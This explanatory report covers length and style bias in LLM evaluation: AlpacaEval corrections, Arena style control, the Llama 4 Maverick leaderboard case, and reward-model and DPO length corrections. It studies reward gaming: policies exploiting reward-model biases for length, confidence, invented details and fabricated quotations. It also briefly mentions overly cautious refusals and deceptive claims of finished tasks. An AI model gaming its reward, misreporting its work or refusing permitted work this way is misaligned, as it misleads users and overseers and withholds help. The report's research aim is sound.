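*AdaDPO* (2026) reports that its training method had a larger corrected-minus-raw margin than DPO in 14 of 16 settings, and presents this as a sign that the method exploits length less. This is weak evidence of quality, because the margin tends to grow as answers get shorter, whether they are good or bad. The first version of the constant answer, for example, had a margin of 17 points. The method's higher corrected win rates are better evidence, and it also achieved the best raw win rate of any setting.

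*Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) applies the regression to translations, where the corrected and raw win rates differ by only 1 to 2 points, probably because the source text largely determines how long a translation should be. The regression needs about 400 examples per comparison, so the paper uses raw win rates for its smaller tests. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) instead uses the length control built into a newer version of Arena-Hard. Its training method's score fell from 20.4 to 17.3 after the adjustment but remained higher than those of the alternatives.

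*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) shows how much the choice of correction can matter for newer models. Ayyagari used AlpacaEval's 805 instructions and GPT-4 Turbo baseline, but tested ten newer models with three newer judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three judges gave Qwen3-235B a higher raw win rate than Claude Opus 4.5. Qwen's answers averaged 2,577 characters and Claude's 1,471.

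Ayyagari then adjusted for length in two ways. One kept only the instructions where a model's answer was within 25% of the baseline's length, and the other used a logistic regression for each model. Which of the two models ranked higher then depended on the judge and the method, so there may be no single answer to which is better "at equal length". For example, Gemini and Sonnet preferred Claude Opus 4.5 on the instructions where answers were similar in length.

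In another case, all three judges preferred Qwen3-Next-80B to the larger Qwen3-235B, although vendors' positioning would suggest the opposite. Qwen3-Next-80B wrote longer answers, so length bias could have explained the preference, but the model stayed ahead with every judge under both adjustments.

Small differences on the benchmark mean little. With Gemini as the judge, four of the nine pairs of neighboring models in the raw ranking were too close to distinguish statistically. Most of this uncertainty came from having only 805 instructions, and correcting for length can't remove it.

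## Controlling for length and style in rankings based on human votes

Length also affects rankings based on human votes. Arena (formerly LMArena) began adjusting for length and formatting in August 2024. In the first adjusted ranking, length predicted votes far better than formatting did, and one model fell 12 places. But the adjustment covers only the features its designers measure. A model can still win votes with a warm or confident tone, and errors that voters miss don't lower its rating.

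### From votes to ratings

In each Arena vote, a person compares anonymous answers from two randomly chosen models. According to *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the platform, the site reveals the models' names only after the person votes. Arena's *FAQ* adds that votes people cast after seeing the names don't count toward the ranking.

Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model to these votes with a logistic regression. Each vote becomes a row of numbers, with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for every other model. The regression finds the score for each model that best predicts which side won.

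LMSYS added style control by giving each row four more numbers. These compare the two answers' length in tokens and their counts of Markdown lists, headers and bold passages. The formula becomes

log odds of choosing A over B = β(A) − β(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

where β is the strength of a model, z is the difference between the answers on one feature, and γ measures how strongly votes depend on that feature. Each difference is proportional to the size of the answers:

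z = normalize((feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B))

Before normalization, answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 20/1,020, or 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 20/60, or 0.33. Normalizing puts the four features on a common scale so that their coefficients can be compared.

A model's adjusted rating is its β, which predicts how the model would do if both answers had the same length and formatting. AlpacaEval's regression estimates a separate length effect for each model, but Arena's estimates a single length effect for all models, prompts and voters.

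### The size of the length effect

LMSYS fitted the regression with both kinds of feature and with each kind alone.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |

If one unit of z is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer has 1.28 times the odds of winning (exp(0.249)). Two equally strong models would then split their votes 56% to 44%, which is equivalent to a lead of about 43 Elo points.

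This is fairly good evidence that voters' choices depend on more than which model is stronger overall. The regression includes a separate strength term for each model, so a strong model that always writes long answers can't produce the effect by itself. The length coefficient mostly reflects how the same models do when their answers are longer or shorter than usual.

The coefficient doesn't show that voters are wrong to choose the longer answer. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation could make an answer both longer and better. The group hoped to settle this with randomized trials, but Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), which covers July 2025 to October 2026, doesn't record any.

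The table also shows that a regression can attribute one feature's effect to another. When length is left out, the coefficient for lists rises from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists. Similarly, some of the length coefficient of 0.249 may reflect completeness or correctness, which the regression doesn't include.

Longer answers also tend to win in a separate ranking by Scale AI, based on votes from users of its chat application, who sometimes compare two answers during an ordinary conversation. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reports that an answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. These are raw percentages, so they partly reflect which models write long answers. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash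 from fifth to tenth, while Claude Opus 4.1 rose from second to first.

### Which models moved

The table gives some of the largest changes in Arena's overall ranking in August 2024, along with two leading models for comparison.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April preview) | 11 | 16 | 21 | 18 |
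| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023 preview) | 16 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The two "mini" models ranked level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet before style control, but not after. On the harder prompts, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th with style control, and Grok-2-mini fell from 5th to 13th.

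Ranks exaggerate some of these changes because Arena allows ties. Five models shared sixth place before the adjustment, so a modest loss of points could drop one of them several places. LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but it stayed sixth overall and moved only from fourth to third on the harder prompts.

Controlling for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus much further than controlling for length alone, even though length has the larger coefficient. Controlling for a feature changes a model's rating only if the model's answers differ from its opponents' on that feature, so Opus most likely wrote answers of fairly ordinary length with little formatting.

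### Changes to style control since 2024

Style control began as an option that visitors could switch on. In April 2025, Chen and colleagues tried a version that also included the number of emoji and the answer's tone. A Gemini model sorted tone into five categories, from very negative to very positive. Length still had the largest coefficient, at 0.238, compared with −0.043 for negative tone and 0.029 for very positive tone. Emoji had almost no effect (−0.004).

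Very positive answers won 64% of their comparisons with neutral ones, and very negative answers won 54%. Chen and colleagues think the negative answers did well because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. The effect of tone on votes may therefore depend on the prompt.

Style control was apparently the default for ordinary chat by August 2025, because Arena announced an exception for models that search the web. Style affected votes differently for those models, so Arena ranked them with the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula while it studied the difference. This is a good reason to doubt that one length coefficient suits every kind of request. Within the chat votes, though, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that the style coefficients were fairly stable from April to July 2025.

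Style control was still in use in 2026, according to the FAQ. Chen and colleagues had planned to extend the control for tone and emoji to every category, but the 2024 description by Li and colleagues on Arena's site lists only length, headers, bold and lists. It may omit some later changes.

In May 2026, Arena also added terms to the regression to control for two other biases. It had begun turning a tenth of its one-to-one chats into comparisons between two models. Voters in these comparisons favored the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they were from the same organization as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena also filters out people whose votes look arbitrary, which reduces noise but can't remove a preference that most voters share.

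### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's release of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 showed how much style control could correct. In its announcement, Meta reported that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena. That put it second, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The experimental version was not the model that Meta released. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that Meta's documents described the experimental version as "optimized for conversationality", but only in the fine print. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of its comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that its answers in these comparisons were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons.

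| Version of Maverick | Rank on LMArena |
|---|---|
| Experimental, without style control | 2 |
| Experimental, with style control | 5 |
| Released, on April 12, 2025 | 32 |

Style control therefore lowered the experimental version by only 3 places, while the released version ranked 27 places below that adjusted position. The comparison is rough because many models had nearly equal scores, and The Decoder did not specify whether the released version's rank included style control. But if length and formatting had been the experimental version's only advantages, and style control had measured their effect correctly, the two versions should have ranked much closer.

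The rest of the gap may exist because the experimental version gave better answers, at least for casual conversation. Its style may also have differed in ways that the four features didn't capture. Chen and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because the experimental Maverick dropped when they also controlled for tone and emoji. Its cheerfulness probably mattered more than its emoji, which had almost no effect in their regression. Finally, a single average length effect may have been too small for a model tuned so heavily toward what voters like.

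LMArena responded that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customized for human preference, and said it was updating its policies. Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate accusation that Meta had trained on test questions, and blamed uneven quality on early technical problems at the services running the models. LMArena's rules didn't explicitly forbid the submission, and The Decoder wrote that other developers probably used similar methods.

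The experimental version kept winning votes and placed ninth, slightly ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, when LMArena ranked the April-to-July data without controlling for style. In the ranking based on Scale AI users' votes, the released version was last of 13 models before any adjustment and 12th afterward.

Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants an early score on the public leaderboard to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released one. This rules out a repeat of the Maverick case, but developers may still test several variants privately and learn each one's results. Arena treats a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. Those votes can correct a score that was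 high by luck, but not the advantage a developer gains by choosing the variant whose style voters like best, because new voters will probably like that style too.

### Votes for long answers with errors

Voters may also have been choosing wrong answers in the published Maverick comparisons. A reporter for the technology site Beebom, who read the comparisons for *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*, was baffled that users consistently preferred Llama 4's "often incorrect and overly verbose responses".

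This is one reader's impression, and the article gives no count. The competing answers may also have been wrong, and a model that ranked second must have won many votes, so its comparisons aren't typical of the site. Experiments with planted errors still provide better evidence. In one, Wu and Aji's crowd workers rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones. Arena voters, unlike those workers, write their own prompts and may know more about the subject.

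LMArena has released 140,000 conversations with the votes and the length of each answer. Fact-checkers could find pairs in which one answer is right and the other is wrong, and researchers could then measure whether voters choose the wrong answer more often when it is the longer one.

### Unmeasured style and factual errors

A style-controlled rating still reflects anything that affects votes but isn't in the regression. Confidence is an important example. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, crowd workers reported the fewest errors in assertive answers, which actually contained the most. Arena's four features don't measure confidence, so a model keeps any votes it gains from confident-sounding answers.

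A regression can control only for the features that someone thinks to include. Scale AI included loading time in its regression and found that users preferred answers that took longer to appear. It suspects that people associate the wait with careful thought. The choice of features also changes the ranking. OpenAI's o3 ranked ninth with no controls, fifth with a control for formatting, and eleventh with a control for loading time.

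Like AlpacaEval's correction, style control can't reveal errors that the judges missed. Suppose model A is wrong on 20% of prompts and model B on 10%, independently, and their answers are always alike in style. Voters who notice an error in only one answer choose the other, and otherwise they choose at random.

| Share of errors voters notice | B's win rate | B's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
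| All | 55.0% | 35 |
| One in four | 51.3% | 9 |
| None | 50.0% | 0 |

Style control doesn't change any of these figures, because the answers don't differ in style. If voters notice a quarter of the errors, B leads by only 9 points, although it makes half as many mistakes. Even if they notice every error, its lead is smaller than the roughly 43 points that one unit of extra length was worth in 2024.

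Style control also shares the AlpacaEval correction's other weakness, since it can take away credit for useful detail.

Arena has also begun to rank models on evidence other than votes. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, uses signals such as whether people download the files a model makes or have to correct the model. In October 2026, Arena added an index of failures that includes false attribution and deceptive claims to have finished a task. These measures could reveal mistakes that voters overlook, but they come from sessions where models carry out tasks, so they don't show whether an ordinary chat answer is true.

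Style control changes the ranking but not the votes behind it. Arena publishes some of its votes and also gives model developers conversations from private tests. A reward model trained on the published votes will reproduce the voters' preference for length unless the training corrects for it.

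## Correcting for length during training

To change how models write, developers have to correct the reward model or the training objective, because adjusting a leaderboard for length doesn't affect training. Several methods make answers shorter without an obvious loss of quality on standard tests. The main risk is that training reinforces some other way of scoring well without improving the answers. In a 2026 experiment, a length penalty shortened a model's answers, but the model also became more confident and got many more trivia questions wrong. Length corrections also don't help a judge notice false claims, so some researchers have tried to change how people and models check answers.

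### Reward models that separate length from quality

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, trained a reward model that gives each answer two scores, Q for quality and L for length. The model predicts raters' choices from the sum of the two:

log odds of choosing A over B = [Q(A) + L(A)] − [Q(B) + L(B)]

An extra penalty separates the scores:

penalty = |correlation of Q with length| − correlation of L with length

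The penalty reaches its minimum of −1 when L correlates perfectly with length and Q doesn't correlate with length at all. Another penalty discourages the two scores from relying on the same internal features. After training the reward model, the researchers discard L and train the policy on Q alone.

On held-out comparisons, the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 for an ordinary reward model to 0.01 for Q, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. At each of three matched answer lengths, a group of eight college students preferred policies trained on Q to policies trained on an ordinary reward model plus a length penalty.

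Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, argue that methods like this assume a straight-line relationship between length and score. The researchers trained an ordinary reward model, then a small network to predict its scores from length alone. In their experiments, the predicted score rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token would therefore correct too little for short answers or too much for long ones.

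The researchers don't subtract this curve from the scores. Instead, they continue training the reward model with the loss

preference loss + |correlation between its scores and the curve's predictions|

The reward model and the small network take turns training, eight steps at a time, so the curve keeps up as the scores change.

Zhao and colleagues then used the reward model to relabel preference pairs and trained Qwen2.5-7B on them with DPO. The trained model's answers averaged 174 tokens, and its length-controlled win rate against the starting model was 62.2%. With labels from an ordinary reward model, the figures were 254 tokens and 58.6%. With the team's own version of *ODIN*, they were 244 tokens and 58.9%.

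Both papers report accuracy separately for pairs where raters chose the longer answer and pairs where they chose the shorter one. The last two columns of the table use these figures to estimate how often each reward model picks the longer answer, compared with the raters.

| Reward model | Accuracy when raters chose the longer answer | Accuracy when raters chose the shorter answer | Model picks the longer answer | Raters picked the longer answer |
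|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, *ODIN* data | 86.8% | 39.3% | 78% | 66% |
| *ODIN*, quality score only | 82.4% | 45.4% | 73% | 66% |
| Ordinary, Zhao and colleagues' data | 80.7% | 56.9% | 65% | 58% |
| Zhao and colleagues' corrected model | 73.6% | 65.7% | 57% | 58% |

*ODIN*'s quality score has almost no correlation with length, yet it is higher for the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, more often than raters preferred the longer answer. This is probably because the correlation is calculated across answers to many different prompts, while each pair contains two answers to the same prompt.

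Zhao and colleagues' model picks the longer answer about as often as the raters did. It seems to have lost the extra preference for length that the ordinary reward model added, but it may still have any bias that was in the raters' own choices. Zhao and colleagues also question whether the correlation with length should be zero, since people often value detail and sometimes ask for it.

### A length term in DPO

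DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, added a term for length to the training formula:

log odds of choosing A over B = β × [g(A) − g(B)] + α × (length of A − length of B)

Here g is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, and α sets the strength of the correction.

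Before training, g is zero for every answer. Suppose α is 0.01, one of the values Park and colleagues used, and a rater chose an answer that was 20 tokens longer than the other. The length term is 0.2, so the formula already gives that choice a 55% chance. The pair has less influence on training, because length explains part of the choice. If the chosen answer was 20 tokens shorter, the formula gives it only a 45% chance, and the pair has more influence.

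The researchers trained a small model, Pythia 2.8B, on human preferences about chatbot dialogue and Reddit summaries. The preferred dialogue answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, but ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long. With the length term, the answers stayed much closer in length to those of the starting model.

To find the source of the growth, Park and colleagues also compared answer length with the implicit reward, β × g, that DPO's formula assigns to every answer. Length had little or no relationship with reward on the preference data, but it explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on answers that the trained policy wrote. A test that used only the preference data would therefore have missed most of the bias.

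GPT-4 scored the best runs with the length term close to 20 percentage points higher on dialogue and 15 higher on summaries than ordinary DPO runs that produced answers of the same length. But those ordinary runs used a much larger β, which kept the policy closer to its starting point, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the length term.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues raise this objection in *Reward Bias Substitution*, and they dispute one of the other results. On summaries with β at 0.05, adding the length term lowered the win rate from about 56% to about 45%. Park and colleagues describe the change as not statistically significant, but with 256 answers per setting, a drop of 11 points is about 2.5 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. GPT-4's preference for longer text could explain the drop, since the summaries also became shorter.

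Other changes to DPO have the same aim. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports answers 10% to 40% shorter, with better performance than existing methods.

### Correcting the scores afterward

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, leave both the reward model and the training algorithm alone. They collect a large set of scored answers, estimate the average score at each length with a smooth curve, and subtract the difference the curve predicts:

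corrected gap = [r(A) − r(B)] − [curve(length of A) − curve(length of B)]

In the Schrödinger's cat example, the correct answer scored 0.18 below the longer, wrong one. If the curve showed that answers as long as the wrong one usually score 0.20 higher than answers as long as the correct one, the correct answer would score 0.02 higher after the correction.

This correction takes by far the least compute: one processor can adjust 300,000 scores in 30 seconds. It raised the RewardBench scores of 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points. The researchers also used corrected scores to label preference pairs for DPO, which raised length-controlled win rates by about 7 to 9.5 points over training on the uncorrected scores, according to *Reward Bias Substitution*.

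The method assumes that longer answers are, on average, no better than shorter ones. Like AlpacaEval's correction, it can therefore remove credit for useful detail along with the bias.

Differences between prompts can also distort the curve. Suppose essay questions get 500-word answers that score 3 on average, while simple questions get 100-word answers that score 1. A straight line through these points rises by 0.005 per word. If the reward model gives two equally good essays of 400 and 600 words a score of 3 each, the correction subtracts one point more from the longer essay, which ends up with a lower score.

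Lamparth and colleagues found signs of this problem when they tested the method on five reward models. For each prompt, a small Llama model wrote 64 answers and the reward model picked the best. On AlpacaEval, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037, but among answers to the same prompt, the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Three of the four newer reward models had favored longer answers before the correction, and all four favored shorter ones after it.

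The effect on quality was small and mixed. Answers picked with the corrected scores had length-controlled win rates of 48.2% to 51.2% against answers picked with the original scores. On grade-school math, one reward model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, while the others changed by less than a percentage point.

The correction from *One Bias After Another* removes a pattern linked to length from the reward model's internal activations. In the same test, it did better for four of the five reward models, but its win rate for the fifth was 46.2%. Fein and Lamparth helped develop this correction, so they were comparing their own method with a competitor's, though they used the competitor's standard settings.

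### Prompts that need longer answers

All these methods try to reduce the influence of length for every prompt. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the right amount of correction depends on the prompt.

One study tested two uniform corrections: balancing the preference data, as Singhal and colleagues had done, and using *ODIN*'s two scores. Both weakened the link between score and length but made the reward model less accurate overall. On prompts where annotators favored the longer answer, its failure rate more than doubled, so a uniform correction can do harm when people want the detail.

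Bu and colleagues keep *ODIN*'s separate length score and let the prompt determine how much it counts:

score = Q + w(prompt) × L

The model learns the weight w from data. The table compares policies trained with each correction against a baseline policy trained with an ordinary reward model. The baseline's answers averaged 261 tokens. GPT-4o judged the comparisons, and the remaining ones were ties.

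| Correction | Average length | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced data | 125 tokens | 25% | 45% |
| Length score discarded | 206 tokens | 28% | 31% |
| Length score weighted by prompt | 228 tokens | 37% | 28% |

Only the weighted version won more often than it lost, and its answers were still 13% shorter than the ordinary policy's. These figures come from single training runs, and the corrected versions that wrote longer answers also did better. If GPT-4o favors length, that could explain part of the difference between the corrections, but not why the weighted version beat the ordinary policy, which wrote more.

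The poor result for *ODIN* here also conflicts with the results of the original study, which compared policies at matched lengths. Bu and colleagues compared them after the same amount of training, so the two tests don't measure quite the same thing.

Another approach is to add training examples that separate content from wordiness. Kim, Oh and Lee generate pairs of answers for this purpose in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*. Their method raised a small model's length-controlled win rate from 19.0% to 37.2%, according to *Reward Bias Substitution*. In principle, such pairs can train a reward model to give higher scores for information but not for padding. This depends on the generated answers differing only in the intended way, which was also hard to ensure with the padded answers in *Judging the Judges*.

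### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Making answers shorter can change other things about them. Lamparth and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, with GRPO and a simple length penalty:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (tokens / 100)

The reward model was Skywork-Llama-8B, the same one Li and colleagues had used when their models' answers doubled in length. The researchers took prompts from a general set of instructions, capped answers at 256 tokens during training, and trained four models at each of three values of λ.

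They then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and TriviaQA, which asks for short factual answers without giving options. For TriviaQA, they also asked the models for the probability that each answer was right.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 192 tokens | 204 tokens | 188 tokens | 170 tokens |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
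| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

With the stronger penalty, answers became 17% shorter and MMLU accuracy didn't change, but TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 percentage points and the models' stated confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Training without the penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty caused them. A developer who checked only answer length and MMLU accuracy would have missed the harm and concluded that the penalty worked.

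The gap between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy grew mainly because accuracy fell, although Lamparth and colleagues emphasize the rise in confidence. Confidence was 24 points higher than accuracy without the penalty and 43 points higher with the stronger penalty. Lower accuracy accounted for 15 of the 19 extra points, and higher confidence accounted for the other 4.

The researchers call this reward bias substitution. A reward model usually has several biases, and they tend to be related. If a developer suppresses one, training can push the policy toward another.

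Hedging is a plausible example. Reward models often give lower scores to answers that express doubt, even when the answers are correct. Suppose a 10-token phrase such as "I'm not certain, but it may have been" lowers the score by 0.2. A length penalty with λ = 8 subtracts another 0.8 for the extra tokens. The confident version now leads by 1.0 instead of 0.2, so training pushes the model much harder to drop the phrase, even though the penalty depends only on length.

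The experiment doesn't directly test this explanation, because Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure whether the reward model's preference for confidence drove the change, or whether the models removed hedges from ordinary answers. The explanation also accounts for the higher confidence better than for the lower accuracy. A trivia answer takes only a few words, so the models had room for the right one. The penalty may have damaged their recall in some other way, which a multiple-choice test could miss because the right answer is always among the options.

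The size of the effect is uncertain too. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%, and most of the changes at λ = 4 could be due to chance. The researchers tried only one small model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

Other evidence suggests that the problem is more general. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a test in which a different group applied Singhal and colleagues' length penalty to three models. GPT-4's ratings still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was overly cautious refusals. The paper also cites an audit of the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B that kept answer length fixed. The model gave higher scores to answers with invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official, while a stronger AI judge preferred the answers without them. A policy could learn to exploit these preferences without making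 its answers longer.

### Why a fixed test set can't confirm a correction

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. They check whether it picks the better answer and how strongly its scores depend on length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no metric calculated from such a test set can reliably distinguish a real fix from a shifted bias or an overcorrection, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer.

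This is because training depends on the answers the starting model tends to write, which a fixed test set doesn't show. Suppose a correction raises the score of every short answer by 1, and β is also 1. Under the RLHF formula, training multiplies the odds of a short answer by about 2.7. We can apply this correction to two starting models that each write short answers half the time and sound confident half the time.

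| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers that sound confident | 50% | 80% |
| Long answers that sound confident | 50% | 20% |
| Short answers after training | 73% | 73% |
| Confident answers after training | 50% | 64% |

Both cases use the same reward model, correction and test set, so every test score is the same. But the correction doesn't change model A's confidence, while it makes model B more confident because B's short answers tend to be its confident ones.

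The proof constructs four starting models that differ in a similar way. After the same correction, the first model improves with no side effects, and the second improves but picks up a different bias. The third picks up a different bias without improving, and the fourth gets worse because the correction removed too much. All four get the same result on the test set.

The proof shows that a fixed test can miss these differences, but not how often it does. In one experiment with ten reward models, accuracy on RewardBench still correlated with how well the models selected answers (0.75) and how well they trained policies (0.61). A good test score makes a good policy more likely, so it helps in choosing a reward model, but it can't confirm that a particular correction worked.

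Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published remedies, most of them for length bias. For five, at least one reported setting made the policy's answers worse, though for two of these the evidence came from the researchers' own tests. Studies of another 12 reported better answers but did not adequately check whether other biases had grown. Studies of the remaining 13 did not isolate the remedy's effect on the quality of a policy's answers. None of the studies measured confidence in a trained policy's answers.

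Many of the 25 remedies listed as "not confirmed" in the review may still work well. Lamparth and colleagues proposed the review's standard after most of the work had appeared, and "not confirmed" is a weaker finding than "harmful". But a developer can't assume from the published results that a remedy removes length bias without side effects.

The researchers recommend several checks:

- Use the corrected reward model to train a policy or select answers, then measure the quality of the answers that result. The judge should be independent of the reward model.
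- Measure other features of those answers before and after the correction, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).
- Repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families.
- Measure the link between score and length among answers to the same prompt.
- Report how widely the scores vary before and after. Halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling β.
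- If quality falls, try weaker versions of the correction. An improvement with a weaker version suggests that the original went too far. If no version helps, the correction probably removed useful information.

These checks take more compute than a benchmark run because they involve training several policies. They also cover only the features someone decides to measure, and they need a reliable way to judge quality. Lamparth and colleagues could detect the fall in accuracy because TriviaQA has an answer key, which open-ended advice lacks.

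### Feedback on individual claims

A different kind of remedy is to have raters mark the specific problems in an answer, as Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) did in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They trained separate reward models for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness, so a false sentence could receive a lower reward even if the answer made a good impression overall.

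Scoring individual claims gives the policy much more precise information than a choice between two long answers, but it doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to write more. Suppose each true claim earns one point, each false claim loses one, and 5% of claims are false. An extra claim is then worth 0.9 points on average, so the policy should keep adding them. For an extra claim to be worth nothing on average, the penalty for a false claim would have to be 19 times the reward for a true one.

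Missed errors make this worse. The hurried reader in the earlier example catches only 15% of the errors in a 20-claim answer. If missed errors earn a point like true claims, the penalty for each caught error would have to be about 132 times the reward for a true claim. Claim-level feedback therefore works only if raters check the claims, which takes more work for longer answers.

Wu, Hu and colleagues could also adjust the balance between the three reward models. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, giving relevance more weight made answers shorter but lowered the scores for factual accuracy and completeness. Wu, Hu and colleagues saw this as a conflict between the goals. The scores came from the reward models used in training, so they don't show how much the answers' real quality changed.

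Rubrics are a related method that is cheaper and automated. A language model checks an answer against a list of specific criteria, and the policy is rewarded for each one it meets. Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) studied GRPO training with such rubrics, and *Reward Bias Substitution* summarizes their results. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers tended to meet more of them. Criteria that reward leaving something out had no such link with length.

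A panel of stronger judges also rejected more of the policy's newly credited criteria as undeserved as training went on, 39% early and 65% later. When judges rated the answers without the rubric, the trained model scored higher than the original only on completeness, by about one point on a seven-point scale. It scored lower on factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. This evidence comes from a single training run, but it fairly closely matches the worry that wordiness hides mistakes, because the answers covered more, contained more errors and earned a higher reward from a weak checker.

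### AI critics that help raters find errors

AI models can also do some of the checking. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to write critiques that point out problems in code. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and the model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless, even though most of the tasks in that data did not involve code.

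Those hundreds of errors are direct evidence that ordinary rating misses mistakes and that a critic can catch some of them. A critic could be especially useful for long answers, but the study did not test whether its benefit grows with length.

The critic's main drawback was that it sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead a rater to mark down a correct answer. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones, so human review was still worthwhile. Longer answers may also lead to more false alarms, as they did with Zhang and colleagues' translation metrics, so raters who accept every criticism could penalize correct long answers.
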